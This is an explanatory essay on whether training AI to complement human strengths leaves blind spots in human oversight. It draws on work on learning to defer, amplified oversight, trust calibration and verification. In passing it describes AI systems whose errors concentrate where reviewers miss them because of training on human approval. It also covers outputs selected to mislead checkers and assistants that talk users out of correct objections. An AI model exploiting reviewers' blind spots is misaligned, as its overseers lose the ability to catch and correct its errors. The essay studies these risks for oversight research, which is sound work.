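# Whether training AI to complement humans creates blind spots in oversight

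## Imitation, complementarity and the question of who checks

AI developers can train a system to imitate people or to complement them by doing well what they do badly. Complementary systems are appealing because a person and a machine with different strengths should get more done together than either would alone. But someone has to check the machine's work, and people may be unable to tell whether it is right on tasks they do badly themselves.

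*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for building advanced AI safely, describes a hypothetical AI that writes long and complex contracts, one of them several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers could verify that contract given a very long time, but few clients would pay for that on every draft, and someone still has to sign. The lawyer's job is checking, which means finding out whether an output is right rather than producing it. The detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that she notices, and an unseen error is one she misses. An oversight blind spot is a kind of work that the AI carries out and on which the detection rate is low. Keeping the contract's clauses consistent would be a blind spot if she routinely missed contradictions between clauses a thousand pages apart.

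Shah and colleagues suggest a solution in which a second AI, trained to find flaws in contracts, points to a few lines, and the lawyer judges only whether those lines contain a flaw. This is an example of amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people judge AI output that they could not judge well alone. Their standard for it is that the human's feedback should be as good as if she understood all the AI's reasons for the output and could reflect on it without limit. Many researchers call this scalable oversight, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the newer term because "scalable" can also refer to covering a large number of inputs. They distinguish assistance, where a person sees AI output or AI help before judging, as the lawyer does, from hybridisation, or routing, where a system collects human and AI answers separately and chooses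 one of them for each case.

The imagined contract is hard to check mainly because it is long. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight well before that output exceeds what experts can understand. A contract whose clauses no lawyer could assess even one at a time would pose a different problem, which more reading time would not solve.

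### What each aim rewards

Imitation training teaches an AI to reproduce what people do or say on a task. Where human examples exist, developers can easily score the AI by comparing its work with them, such as its contracts with those that lawyers wrote. But the score also rewards copying the lawyers' mistakes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for misinformation that a model repeats from its training text. If lawyers habitually leave termination clauses ambiguous, a perfect imitator will too. A reviewer with the same habit may well see nothing wrong, so imitation can also have blind spots.

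A system trained to imitate humans does not make only human errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that language-model training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none. A reviewer therefore may not find an imitation-trained system's errors familiar.

Complement training aims at the joint result of human and AI, so that the AI improves most where people are weak. For this, developers need a measure of the joint result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* offers a compact one. Let *K* be the computing budget, *L* the minutes of human time, and *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*) the performance that results. The person alone achieves *f*(0, *L*), the AI alone achieves *f*(*K*, 0), and the two have complementarity when

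*f*(*K*, *L*) > max{*f*(0, *L*), *f*(*K*, 0)}.

Suppose a lawyer working alone finds 70 of 100 faults in a contract and an AI working alone finds 80. If the two together find 78, they have improved on the lawyer but have not reached complementarity, because the AI alone finds more. An AI that finds only the 70 faults the lawyer would have found anyway also adds little by this measure, since the gains come from the 30 she misses.

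Doing a task well and helping with it well seem to be different abilities. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had language models either do seven work tasks themselves or write advice for a weaker model that then did them. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the task best was not the best adviser. On three tasks, the weaker model did better alone than with advice from any model. The worker and the judges were all language models, so the study doesn't show how a human worker would have fared.

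Developers commonly fine-tune language models on human ratings of their output, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This adds a third training aim to the comparison because it rewards whatever a rater endorses, which may differ from both what a person would have written and what helps the person and the AI succeed together.

### The case for complementary AI

The argument for complementary AI is largely economic. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) starts from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks researchers, firms and governments have pursued human-like AI too much. Workers lose bargaining power, both over pay and in politics, when machines can do their jobs. A fully automated economy could still share out its proceeds, but the recipients would depend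 on whoever controlled the technology and would struggle to resist if the terms changed. The "trap" is an equilibrium in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

This rests on an idea from the economics of ownership, that whoever controls an asset essential to production gets a say in decisions as well as a higher income. Knowledge in a worker's head is such an asset, and no firm can legally own it. Once someone has codified that knowledge in a machine, a firm can own it, sell it and concentrate it.

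Brynjolfsson also argues that imitation creates less value. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated every job that existed in Greece 3,500 years ago, the Greeks would have gained a life of leisure, but machines would still have treated their illnesses with bloodletting. Most of the value that economies have created since then came from goods and services that no ancient king could have had. Brynjolfsson therefore advises working on challenges that are "easy for machines and hard for humans".

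This advice is persuasive as economics, but it also directs AI toward the tasks where human checkers have the least skill of their own to draw on. Brynjolfsson counts machines' ability to grasp things "incomprehensible to the human brain" among their merits. Under this approach, people remain indispensable to production, which protects their wages, but they may still be unable to tell whether the machine is right.

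Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) apply the economic argument to AI testing in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*. Most benchmarks test AI systems alone, and they think this steers developers towards replacing people, since a field tends to improve what it measures. They propose centaur evaluations, in which a human and an AI solve a task together. The test's designers specify who takes part and with what training, what each party can see and do, and how to score the outcome. They then report results for the person alone, the AI alone and the pair, along with the value of one more minute of human time.

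The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page lists how well a model works with a user who needs to check its output among the things that are hard to capture with solo benchmarks. The proposal therefore leaves room for checking, but whether a given centaur evaluation measures it depends on the scoring. If the scorer knows the right answers, every error the human misses lowers the joint score, so training on that score rewards the AI for making its errors rare or easy to catch. If the score is based only on the user's satisfaction, errors the user misses don't lower it.

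Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. Haupt and Brynjolfsson want an economy in which human labour stays relevant. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that team tests would also encourage useful abilities that solo benchmarks neglect, such as asking questions, admitting uncertainty and helping people learn. For work in which the AI decides and a human supervises, they would prioritise the error detection rate and how well the supervisor's attention holds up.

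They also sketch a first study. Participants would resolve real issues from open-source software projects under four conditions: human alone, AI alone, both working together in real time, and both working in turns. The researchers would record how many issues got resolved and how often participants were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions, and would test participants' unaided skill before and after. The study would therefore measure joint performance and checking on the same tasks.

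Kulveit and colleagues concede that trials with people are slow and expensive. They suggest using simulated humans for early screening, but warn that current simulations probably underrepresent fatigue and cognitive bias. This is a particular problem for studying checking, because fatigue and bias are among the reasons people miss errors. A developer who relied on simulated reviewers that never got tired would probably overestimate how often real reviewers catch errors.

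### Three claims and their comparisons

The worry about complement training runs three claims together:

1. Complement training moves AI work towards tasks that people do badly.
2. People who do a task badly also check it badly.
3. More harmful errors therefore go unseen than would under the alternatives.

Brynjolfsson's advice to researchers makes the move towards human weak spots plausible, but how far the AI's effort shifts depends on the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. An AI might also improve the joint result by doing a familiar task in a way that makes the output easier for its partner to use.

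The link between being able to do a task and being able to check it is more open to dispute. Shah and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory, which distinguishes problems a computer can solve easily from problems whose solutions it can verify easily. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to fill in. On this view, a person who does a task poorly can still judge the result reasonably well, though Shah and colleagues allow that some AI behaviour may be too difficult for a human to evaluate.

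*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, describes a dilemma that supports the opposite view. An officer can weigh a narrow tool's risk score against context the tool lacks, but a general-purpose system takes over the analysis itself. Officers who could judge that analysis unaided would not need the system, and those who cannot would have to redo the work to verify it properly.

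The dilemma applies only where checking work takes about as much effort as doing it. Judging a few highlighted lines of a contract takes less effort than drafting it. But while a lawyer who confirms one flaw knows the contract is defective, she can rely on a report of no flaws only as far as she has reason to trust the flaw-finder.

A difference in strengths may even help the checker. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that when humans and models make different mistakes, combining their judgements could give a stronger check than either provides alone. The benefit depends on error correlation, the extent to which human and AI errors fall on the same cases. Shi and colleagues add that assistance must make errors easier to detect and preserve the corrections that people then make, which an assistant fails to do if it talks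 its user out of a correct objection.

The claim about unseen errors is a comparison, and some arithmetic shows why it does not simply follow from the other two. If an AI produces *n* outputs with an average of *e* errors in each, people detect a share *d* of those errors, and each error that gets through does harm *h* on average, then the expected unseen harm is

*U* = *n* × *e* × (1 − *d*) × *h*.

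In a hypothetical example, a complement-trained AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch 30 percent of them, so 14 go unseen. An imitation-trained AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch 80 percent, so 20 go unseen. Reviewers catch a much smaller share of the complement-trained system's errors, but fewer get through. If its owners use it three times as often because it works so well, 42 errors get through, more than the imitation-trained system's 20. The ranking could reverse again if the imitation-trained system's errors are more harmful on average.

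So a low detection rate means little without a baseline. Isolating the effect of the training aim requires a comparison with an imitation-trained AI on the same tasks. A clean comparison is hard, partly because good human examples are scarce for tasks that people do badly, and partly because training on approval confounds the results.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows how much that second difficulty matters and comes closest to stating the worry outright. It argues that when AI systems carry out safety research, their errors will concentrate among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Some will also look unlike human mistakes. An AI doing this research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being examined that it is facing a test for scheming, which a human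 researcher would be unlikely to do. But the paper traces the concentration of hard-to-spot errors to training on human approval, and an imitation-trained model later tuned on human ratings would face the same pressure. Hidden errors in automated safety research are therefore weak evidence against complement training in particular.

The second comparison is with people working alone, who also miss errors. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Reviewers had missed the error, and it took further research to find it. The damage an unseen error does therefore depends on feedback latency, the time it takes to find out whether an output was right. Bowkis and colleagues worry about AI safety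 research because a mistaken safety assessment might not be discovered until a dangerous system has been released.

The remaining alternative is to leave the task undone. This produces no AI errors and may be the right choice where a mistake would be catastrophic, but it also leaves human errors unseen. If nobody compares the clauses of a several-thousand-page contract with one another, any contradictions its human drafters introduced will remain.

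## How training for the joint result moves an AI's effort

Small classifiers offer the clearest test of whether complement training moves an AI's effort towards tasks that people do badly. Researchers can train one version for its own accuracy and another for the joint result, then compare where each one makes errors on the same cases.

Much of this research grew out of learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced in *Predict Responsibly*. In this approach, a model either answers a case or passes it to a person. Earlier systems penalised the model by a fixed amount for each pass, so it passed whenever it was unsure enough. *Predict Responsibly* replaced the fixed penalty with the person's own error on the case. The paper gives the example of a melanoma detector that does badly on tumours without pigment. The older method would pass these to a doctor, but if the doctor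 is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer. In experiments on predicting reoffending and patients' health, a second classifier stood in for the human, and the researchers randomly flipped 30 percent of its answers for one group. The model then kept more of that group's cases and passed on more from the group where the stand-in was reliable. The model's answers were final, so no person looked at the cases it kept.

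*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) adapted the classifier itself to the human expert. Its training loss includes a weight on the cases the expert gets right. With the weight at zero, the classifier learns to label only from the cases the expert gets wrong. On artificial data, with a classifier too simple to fit every case, this setting beat the usual two-step method, which trains the classifier alone and then compares its confidence with an estimate of the expert's, by 6.4 percentage points. In a test on small photographs, with a simulated annotator who was right 95.2 percent of the time, training for the joint result led the AI to label fewer images but label them more accurately. A version of the new method labelled about 52 percent of the images itself and got 99.2 percent of those right, while the two-step method labelled 79 percent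 and got 96.1 percent right. Overall accuracy was 96.3 percent against 95.1. Later research, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces, extended learning to defer to cover several experts and numerical predictions.

### A loss that depends on who will answer

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, show most directly how the errors move. For each case their system decides whether to pay a cost *c* to ask a person. Let *y* be the right answer, *h* the person's answer, *m* the model's prediction and *u* the value of the final answer. Let *q* be 1 if the system asks and 0 if it does not. In the simplified version that worked best, the system adopts the person's answer whenever it asks for one, and the aim is to maximise the average of

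*q* · (*u*(*y*, *h*) − *c*) + (1 − *q*) · *u*(*y*, *m*).

Gradual training cannot adjust a switch that is either on or off, so during training *q* can take any value between 0 and 1. The system then minimises a combined loss,

ℓ(*y*, *q* · *h* + (1 − *q*) · *m*) + *cq*.

The expression inside the brackets blends the person's answer with the model's, and ℓ penalises any difference between the blend and the right answer. The last term adds a penalty for asking the person. Because *m* and *q* appear in one loss, training jointly adjusts the model and the decision to ask.

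Wilder and colleagues point out that when *q* is close to 1, the loss depends only weakly on the model's own prediction. Suppose the person is right and *q* is 0.9. If the model gives the right answer no probability, the blend still gives that answer 0.9, and if the model is certain of the right answer, the blend gives it 1. Under the logarithmic loss that is standard in classification, moving from the first prediction to the second reduces the loss only from 0.11 to 0. With *q* at 0.1, the same improvement reduces it from 2.3 to 0. Training therefore puts strong pressure on the model to improve on cases it will probably answer alone, and very little on cases where a person will probably step in and get it right.

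That relief depends on the person being right, so training directs the model's effort toward the cases people get wrong. When the person is wrong, all the weight on the right answer has to come from the model's share of the blend. Under logarithmic loss, the pressure on the model is then as strong at a *q* of 0.9 as at 0.1, and training also pushes *q* down.

### Where the errors went

The experiments compared joint training with a "fixed" approach, which first trains the model for its own accuracy and then determines when to ask a person. Each approach had two designs. A discriminative design learned directly when to ask. A value-of-information design estimated how much a person's answer would improve the result and consulted the person if the improvement exceeded the cost of asking.

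One task came from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. The human answer was a single volunteer's label, and the right answer was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers. Training used 10,000 galaxies and testing used 4,000. The other task, from the CAMELYON16 competition, was to detect spreading breast cancer in slides of lymph-node tissue. A panel of pathologists under realistic time pressure supplied the human answers for 127 slides, and a pathologist with unlimited time supplied the right ones. Another 270 slides without the panel's answers were used for pretraining.

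Wilder and colleagues measured total loss, which adds the cost of questions to the cost of errors. On galaxies, joint training cut the loss of the simplest value-of-information models by 39 percent on average across a range of question costs, and the loss of two-layer models by about 9 percent. Gains were smaller on the cancer slides, where the simplest discriminative model improved by up to 20 percent and deeper models tied with their fixed counterparts or improved by around 2 percent. With so few slides, some of the value-of-information differences were not statistically significant.

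Joint training helped most when the model was too small to get everything right. On the cancer slides, two-layer discriminative models with 50 hidden units did equally well under either approach, but with 20 units joint training cut the loss by up to 15 percent. A small model can't avoid all errors, but joint training affects which ones it makes. Joint training also helped when some errors counted more than others. When the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, joint training did up to 10 percent better even with 50 units.

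The shift in errors is clearest on the cancer slides. Wilder and colleagues used two image features to identify a region with 10 percent of the slides but more than 68 percent of the pathologists' errors. In that region, the fixed model was wrong 29 percent of the time and the jointly trained model was never wrong. The jointly trained model made more errors than the fixed one in another region, where the pathologists were almost perfect. This matches claim 1, but the scale is tiny. Ten percent of 127 slides is about 13, so the improvement amounts to roughly four slides, and the net effect of joint training was a 2 percent reduction in total loss.

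The galaxy results are less clear-cut, because the division of labour followed the machine's weaknesses as well as the volunteers'. The jointly trained system queried people more often on classes that were hard for the machine, and less often on an easy class that made up over 70 percent of the images. On one class, the jointly trained model was worse than the fixed model when working alone but better when paired with a person.

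People also supplied the right answers in both tasks, which matters for oversight. A volunteer working alone or a pathologist in a hurry does these tasks badly, but more human effort would still expose the model's errors, just as a lawyer given enough time could verify the long contract. A more practical danger comes from the cases where the model got worse. Its errors there do little harm while a pathologist answers those cases. If a hospital later dropped the pathologist to save money, its model would do worse on those slides than one trained for accuracy alone.

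### When the person can accept or redo

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), a person sees every recommendation along with the AI's confidence in it, and chooses whether to accept it or do the task herself. A correct decision adds 1 to the score, a wrong one subtracts β, and doing the task herself subtracts λ for the effort. She is right with probability *a* on any case, and the AI is right with probability *p*, which she assumes equals its reported confidence.

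Accepting is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)β on average, and redoing the task is worth *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ. Collecting terms, accepting is at least as good when

(1 + β)*p* − β ≥ (1 + β)*a* − β − λ,

which simplifies to

*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β).

With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, a perfect human accepts only when the AI's confidence is at least 0.75. At a confidence of 0.7, accepting would earn her 0.4 on average, while redoing the task would earn 0.5 for certain. For a human who is right 70 percent of the time, the threshold falls to 0.45. On a yes-or-no task, the AI's preferred answer always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so this second human accepts everything. Even when the AI is guessing at random, accepting earns her 0 on average, while redoing the task would lose her 0.1 on average.

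With these payoffs, her best policy is to accept everything. The less skilled the person, the more of the AI's answers go through without any human judgement. Higher stakes restore some of that judgement: if the penalty for a mistake is 5 instead of 1, her threshold rises to about 0.62, and she redoes the most doubtful cases. All of this depends on the AI's confidence being accurate. Both people accept some wrong answers from an overconfident AI, but the perfect human still redoes some of its doubtful cases, while the weaker one redoes none. The set-up also leaves out any way to check an answer with less work than redoing the whole task.

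Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected utility under this policy. The retrained classifiers were generally less accurate on uncertain cases, which the person would redo anyway, but made more high-confidence predictions. The training usually helped more when the human was less accurate. On MIMIC, a set of hospital records used to predict deaths, expected utility rose by 0.066 with a perfect human and by 0.127 with one who was right 80 percent of the time.

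This complicates claim 1. The person in the model is equally good at every case, so she has no weak spots for the AI's effort to move towards. The effort moves to the cases where she will accept the AI's answer, which are the ones that are easy for the AI. In both studies, training improves the AI where its answer will decide the outcome. If people do a task badly, training will therefore improve the AI at it only when the system, or the person, hands that task to the AI.

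The gains were also partly an artefact of the measure. With a linear classifier on MIMIC, expected utility rose by 0.066, but measured utility, which counts the actual decisions and the effort spent, fell by 0.035. Expected utility increases with the probability the classifier assigns to the right answer, so it can rise when the classifier only assigns more probability to answers it already had right. Measured utility fell on all four real datasets, with both linear classifiers and small neural networks. Exhaustive searches over simplified versions of the data showed the same mismatch, so poor optimisation was not the only cause.

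On MIMIC, the original classifier was 88.1 percent accurate, so the team would score 0.762 if the human accepted every answer. It actually scored 0.800, so redoing cases added about 0.04. The retrained classifier was 87.7 percent accurate, which would give 0.754 if the human accepted every answer. The team scored 0.765, so redoing cases added only about 0.01. Training for the team's result seems to have removed most of the benefit of having a human who could step in, largely because the AI so rarely reported low confidence.

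Training had the opposite effect on FICO, a credit-risk dataset. The retrained classifier was always uncertain, so the person made every decision herself. Bansal and colleagues think this may make sense, because the team's expected utility with the original classifier was 0.487, less than the 0.5 a perfect human gets alone. But the team's measured utility with the original classifier was 0.575, and retraining removed that advantage over working alone.

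These experiments used a formula in place of real people. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting whatever a confident AI recommends "can be dangerous" in practice, because a model with a good record can still fail when conditions change.

### What happens to trust

An AI that is worse where people are strong will often contradict them when they are confident. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that this erodes trust and leads people to ignore the AI on the cases where they need it. In their model, a person follows her own judgement when she is confident. When she is unsure, the probability that she takes the AI's advice equals how often it agrees with her on the cases she is confident about.

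The researchers tested several training aims on pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. They simulated the people using 4,644 annotations from a pilot study. One of the AIs learned to reproduce people's answers, mainly where people were confident, so this is one of the few comparisons that include something close to imitation training. People alone were right 65.1 percent of the time.

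| Training aim | AI alone (% right) | Simulated team (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Agreement with people | 61.7 | 60.7 |
| Accuracy where people are unsure | 61.0 | 70.0 |
| Team accuracy, including trust | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Ensemble of agreeing and complementary models | 82.6 | 75.1 |

The complementary AI was about nine points less accurate than the standard one when working alone, but its team did slightly better. The imitator's team did worse than people with no AI, presumably because its agreement with people on everyday objects led them to take its advice on dogs. The best team used an ensemble, which shows the more confident specialist's answer.

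The ensemble's success should worry anyone who relies on the person as a check. In this model, agreeing with her where she is confident never changes her decisions there and only makes her more willing to accept advice where she is unsure. She extends trust formed on cases she can judge to cases she can't. The agreeing model learned to match her answers whether or not they were right, so its agreement is poor evidence that the other model can identify dogs.

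### Looking for what researchers would miss

*Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) describes a system designed to target a human weak spot. The system proposes materials that might have a useful property, or existing drugs that might treat a disease. It uses a network of authors, materials and properties built from published papers to estimate how easily researchers could make each connection, and the text of the literature to estimate how plausible the connection is. A parameter from −1 to 1 controls how the two estimates are combined. At −1 the system proposes whatever researchers are most likely to reach, at 0 it considers only plausibility, and at 1 it proposes whatever they are least likely to reach, however implausible. The designers build the avoidance of human ideas into the formula, so the training does not use a joint score.

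The system is easy to test when it is set to predict human discoveries. Sourati and Evans gave it only the literature up to a certain date and counted how many of its proposals researchers later took up. Up to 38 percent of its proposed COVID-19 treatments entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10 percent for a system that used only the content of papers.

That test fails at the other end of the dial, because proposals that researchers are unlikely to reach are also unlikely to appear in later papers. For the proposals that researchers did eventually reach, the average wait, or feedback latency, grew as the dial moved away from human thinking and towards human blind spots. This held for the energy-related properties and for 70 percent of the diseases other than COVID-19. Researchers reached no COVID-19 proposals from settings above 0.4 during the study period.

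Sourati and Evans therefore scored the unexplored proposals with other models, which they had for about 45 percent of the properties. For materials that turn heat into electricity they used calculations from quantum physics, and for diseases, a drug's closeness to the disease in a network of interacting proteins. They ran no new laboratory experiments. Average scores held up until the dial reached about 0.4, while the chance that researchers would find the proposals themselves dropped sharply around 0. The most consistently promising settings lay between 0.2 and 0.3. The evidence is encouraging but indirect. A drug's closeness to a disease in a protein network does not show that it will cure patients, and models built on accepted theory may score valuable ideas too low if the theory does not cover them.

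However, people may still be able to check an idea they failed to think of, so an AI can work where they rarely look and still produce only ideas they can check. Sourati and Evans took inspiration from the information scientist Don Swanson, who noticed that one body of research linked Raynaud's disorder to blood viscosity and another showed that fish oil reduces blood viscosity. Nobody had connected the two findings before. Once Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, researchers could test the idea with ordinary experiments, which later supported it. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes the system's proposals as "unfamiliar but understandable" to scientists and contrasts them with predictions that no scientist could understand.

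### From small classifiers to general-purpose AI

The classifiers that Wilder and Bansal's teams trained had to give up accuracy in one place to gain it in another, and a large model may not have to. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, compared joint training with training in two stages, where the classifier learns without regard to the human. They measured the richness of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, roughly the number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. Let *d* be this number for the classifier and *r* the same number for the rule that decides when to defer. For yes-or-no tasks, the worst-case advantage Δ of joint training, in the best-chosen families of that richness, satisfies

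1/(*d* + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ *r*/*d*.

If *d* is 9, there is always some task and some expert for which joint training reduces the error rate by at least 10 percentage points. If *d* is 1,000 and *r* is 10, a well-chosen family limits that reduction to at most one point for any task and expert. Deferring to a person may still be worthwhile, but the classifier can be trained without any information about her. Mozannar and Sontag reach a compatible result for a classifier with no limits. The most accurate classifier is also the best one for the team, and the human's abilities affect only which cases it passes on.

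If that carries over to general-purpose AI, training a large model to complement people would not necessarily make it worse at what people do well. A highly accurate model could have similar abilities under either aim. Any blind spots would then come mainly from the tasks people hand over to it.

It may not carry over fully. The theorem ignores the limits of training data, and limited data can force the same choices as limited model size. With only 2,000 training images, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method reached 70.1 percent accuracy and the two-step method 62.3 percent. Developers of general-purpose models must still choose which tasks to collect data for, and Brynjolfsson's advice to favour what humans find hard would influence that choice however large the model. The theorem also covers only systems that answer or defer, whereas language models often give advice. The CentaurBench results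 suggest that greater ability does not by itself make a model a better adviser.

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model directly to complement an existing recommendation, such as an image model's estimate that a patient has heart trouble. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, learns to pick out findings in an accompanying text that the recommendation does not already reflect. The reward is how much better the best possible decision becomes when someone has the findings as well as the recommendation. A finding that does not appear in the text earns nothing, which discourages the model from inventing evidence.

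In a study with 232 participants, people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, and the majority verdict of a large pool of annotators counted as the right answer. Participants who saw only one group's verdict as a recommendation were right 49.8 percent of the time. Adding the model's findings raised accuracy to 60.9 percent. The researchers had also trained the same base model only to predict the right answer. Its predictions carried at least as much information about the answer as the findings did, yet participants who saw them were right only 48.2 percent of the time.

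Here the training moved the AI's effort to what the existing recommendation had missed. A reader could compare the output with the text, which makes it easier to check than a bare verdict. But the study measured how accurate people's decisions were, which does not show how often they noticed a misleading finding. Guo and colleagues also warn that their method filters out rare findings, some of which matter to experts. When they showed the system's output on radiology reports to two physicians, one, a cardiologist, noticed that it had left out a patient's history of heart problems. A doctor with less training in cardiology might not have noticed the omission.

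## Whether people who do a task badly also check it badly

Claim 2 holds for some tasks and fails for others, depending mostly on why people do the task badly. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to describe how some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Building an app like Instagram takes a team years, but anyone can check in minutes whether it posts photos. Using the app won't show whether it leaks passwords, so the ease of checking also depends on what the checker wants to know.

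Checking a task can also take as much work as doing it, or more. In an announcement of the post, reproduced by OKX, Wei says that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. In the Chinese commentary *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (roughly, "AI will do whatever is easy to verify"), NOTA6 (2026) says that confirming every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

### Why people do the task badly

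Claim 2 is usually false when people fail because there are too many possibilities to search. The Jacobian conjecture is a good example. It concerns polynomial mappings, which move each point in space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a mapping stretches space around each point, and the conjecture was that if this number is the same nonzero value everywhere, the mapping must be reversible. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a counterexample in three dimensions that fits into a single post on X. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it moves several points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Mathematicians had looked for such a formula for decades, but checking this one takes only some algebra and a few substitutions.

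People who are bad at searching for a solution can still check one when the search produces something they can inspect. If an AI reports that it has found the shortest possible delivery route, a driver can easily confirm that the route visits every address. But confirming that no shorter route exists would take a proof or another search.

When the material is too long, as with the enormous contract, checking is still easier than doing, because reading is faster than writing. But checking can take even experts a long time. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) it took months to verify.

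People may also lack knowledge. If they lack only a fact, they can often confirm it once they have it. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a test of web research, can require visiting around 100 websites, but Wei notes that the answers are easy to verify. Judging an argument without the relevant training is much harder, because reading the argument doesn't provide that training. A patient who reads a cardiologist's reasoning carefully still can't tell whether it is sound.

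Other people may have that training, even if they could not have done the task either. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements resembling a square grid were essentially the best possible. An internal OpenAI model disproved this with an argument that the field had failed to find. Outside mathematicians were able to follow the proof, check it, and write a companion paper explaining it.

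Claim 2 is closest to true when people's perception is too coarse for the task. A label such as "cancer" contains no steps to inspect, so a pathologist can check it only by looking at the slide and reaching her own verdict. Suppose she is right on a fraction *a* of the hard slides, and is equally likely to be right whether the AI is right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question, she disagrees with a wrong answer exactly when she is right, so she catches a fraction *a* of the AI's errors, the same as her accuracy at the task. She also wrongly objects to a fraction 1 − *a* of the AI's correct answers.

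Suppose a pathologist checks an AI's readings of 100 slides. If she is right 60 percent of the time and the AI is right on 90 of the slides, she catches 6 of its 10 errors and disputes 36 of its 90 correct answers. Only one in seven of her objections is justified, and a hospital that acted on all of them would reduce its accuracy from 90 percent to 60. More time or a better microscope would help her check the AI, but only by making her better at reading slides.

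Finally, NOTA6 points out that a scientific hypothesis can be easy to propose but take years to test. Such delays make checking harder, whoever does it. An expert will probably spot a bad argument for a forecast sooner than a novice, but a convincing argument for a wrong forecast can mislead both. Being good at the task therefore helps a checker less here than it does with slides.

All of these comparisons become less favourable if something selects outputs for their ability to mislead, which training on human approval could do without anyone intending it. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. A reviewer may cope well with ordinary programs and still fail on ones that somebody chose to confuse her. She can avoid this by rejecting every program she can't follow, but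 she will then reject some good ones.

### Proofs that people could not find

Formal mathematics provides the best counterexample to claim 2. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, so an efficient method almost certainly doesn't exist. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years.

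The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, Moshkovitz, found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". When she asked an AI model called Astra for two of the argument's basic claims, it had to assemble them from statements scattered across the paper.

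The leading specialists had failed to prove the conjecture and could barely read the proof. By the usual standards of reviewing, this would be a severe oversight blind spot. But the paper came with a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Every step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by a fixed rule, so checking a proof doesn't require understanding why it works. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that this makes writing proofs an excellent use of language models. If a model makes up nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model must try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine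 it far more thoroughly than they could everything the model writes.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture shows how far this can separate checking from doing. It held that a single polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides limits how many edges the shortest path between two corners can have, on any polytope (a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions). In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof by an AI.

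Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepted the result without looking at the proof, because it had a Lean certificate. Huiberts has the background to read the paper, having worked on the simplex method, which solves optimisation problems by moving along the edges of polytopes. Inspecting an example would have been hopeless because, according to an AI that Huiberts asked, the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with ten quintillion digits.

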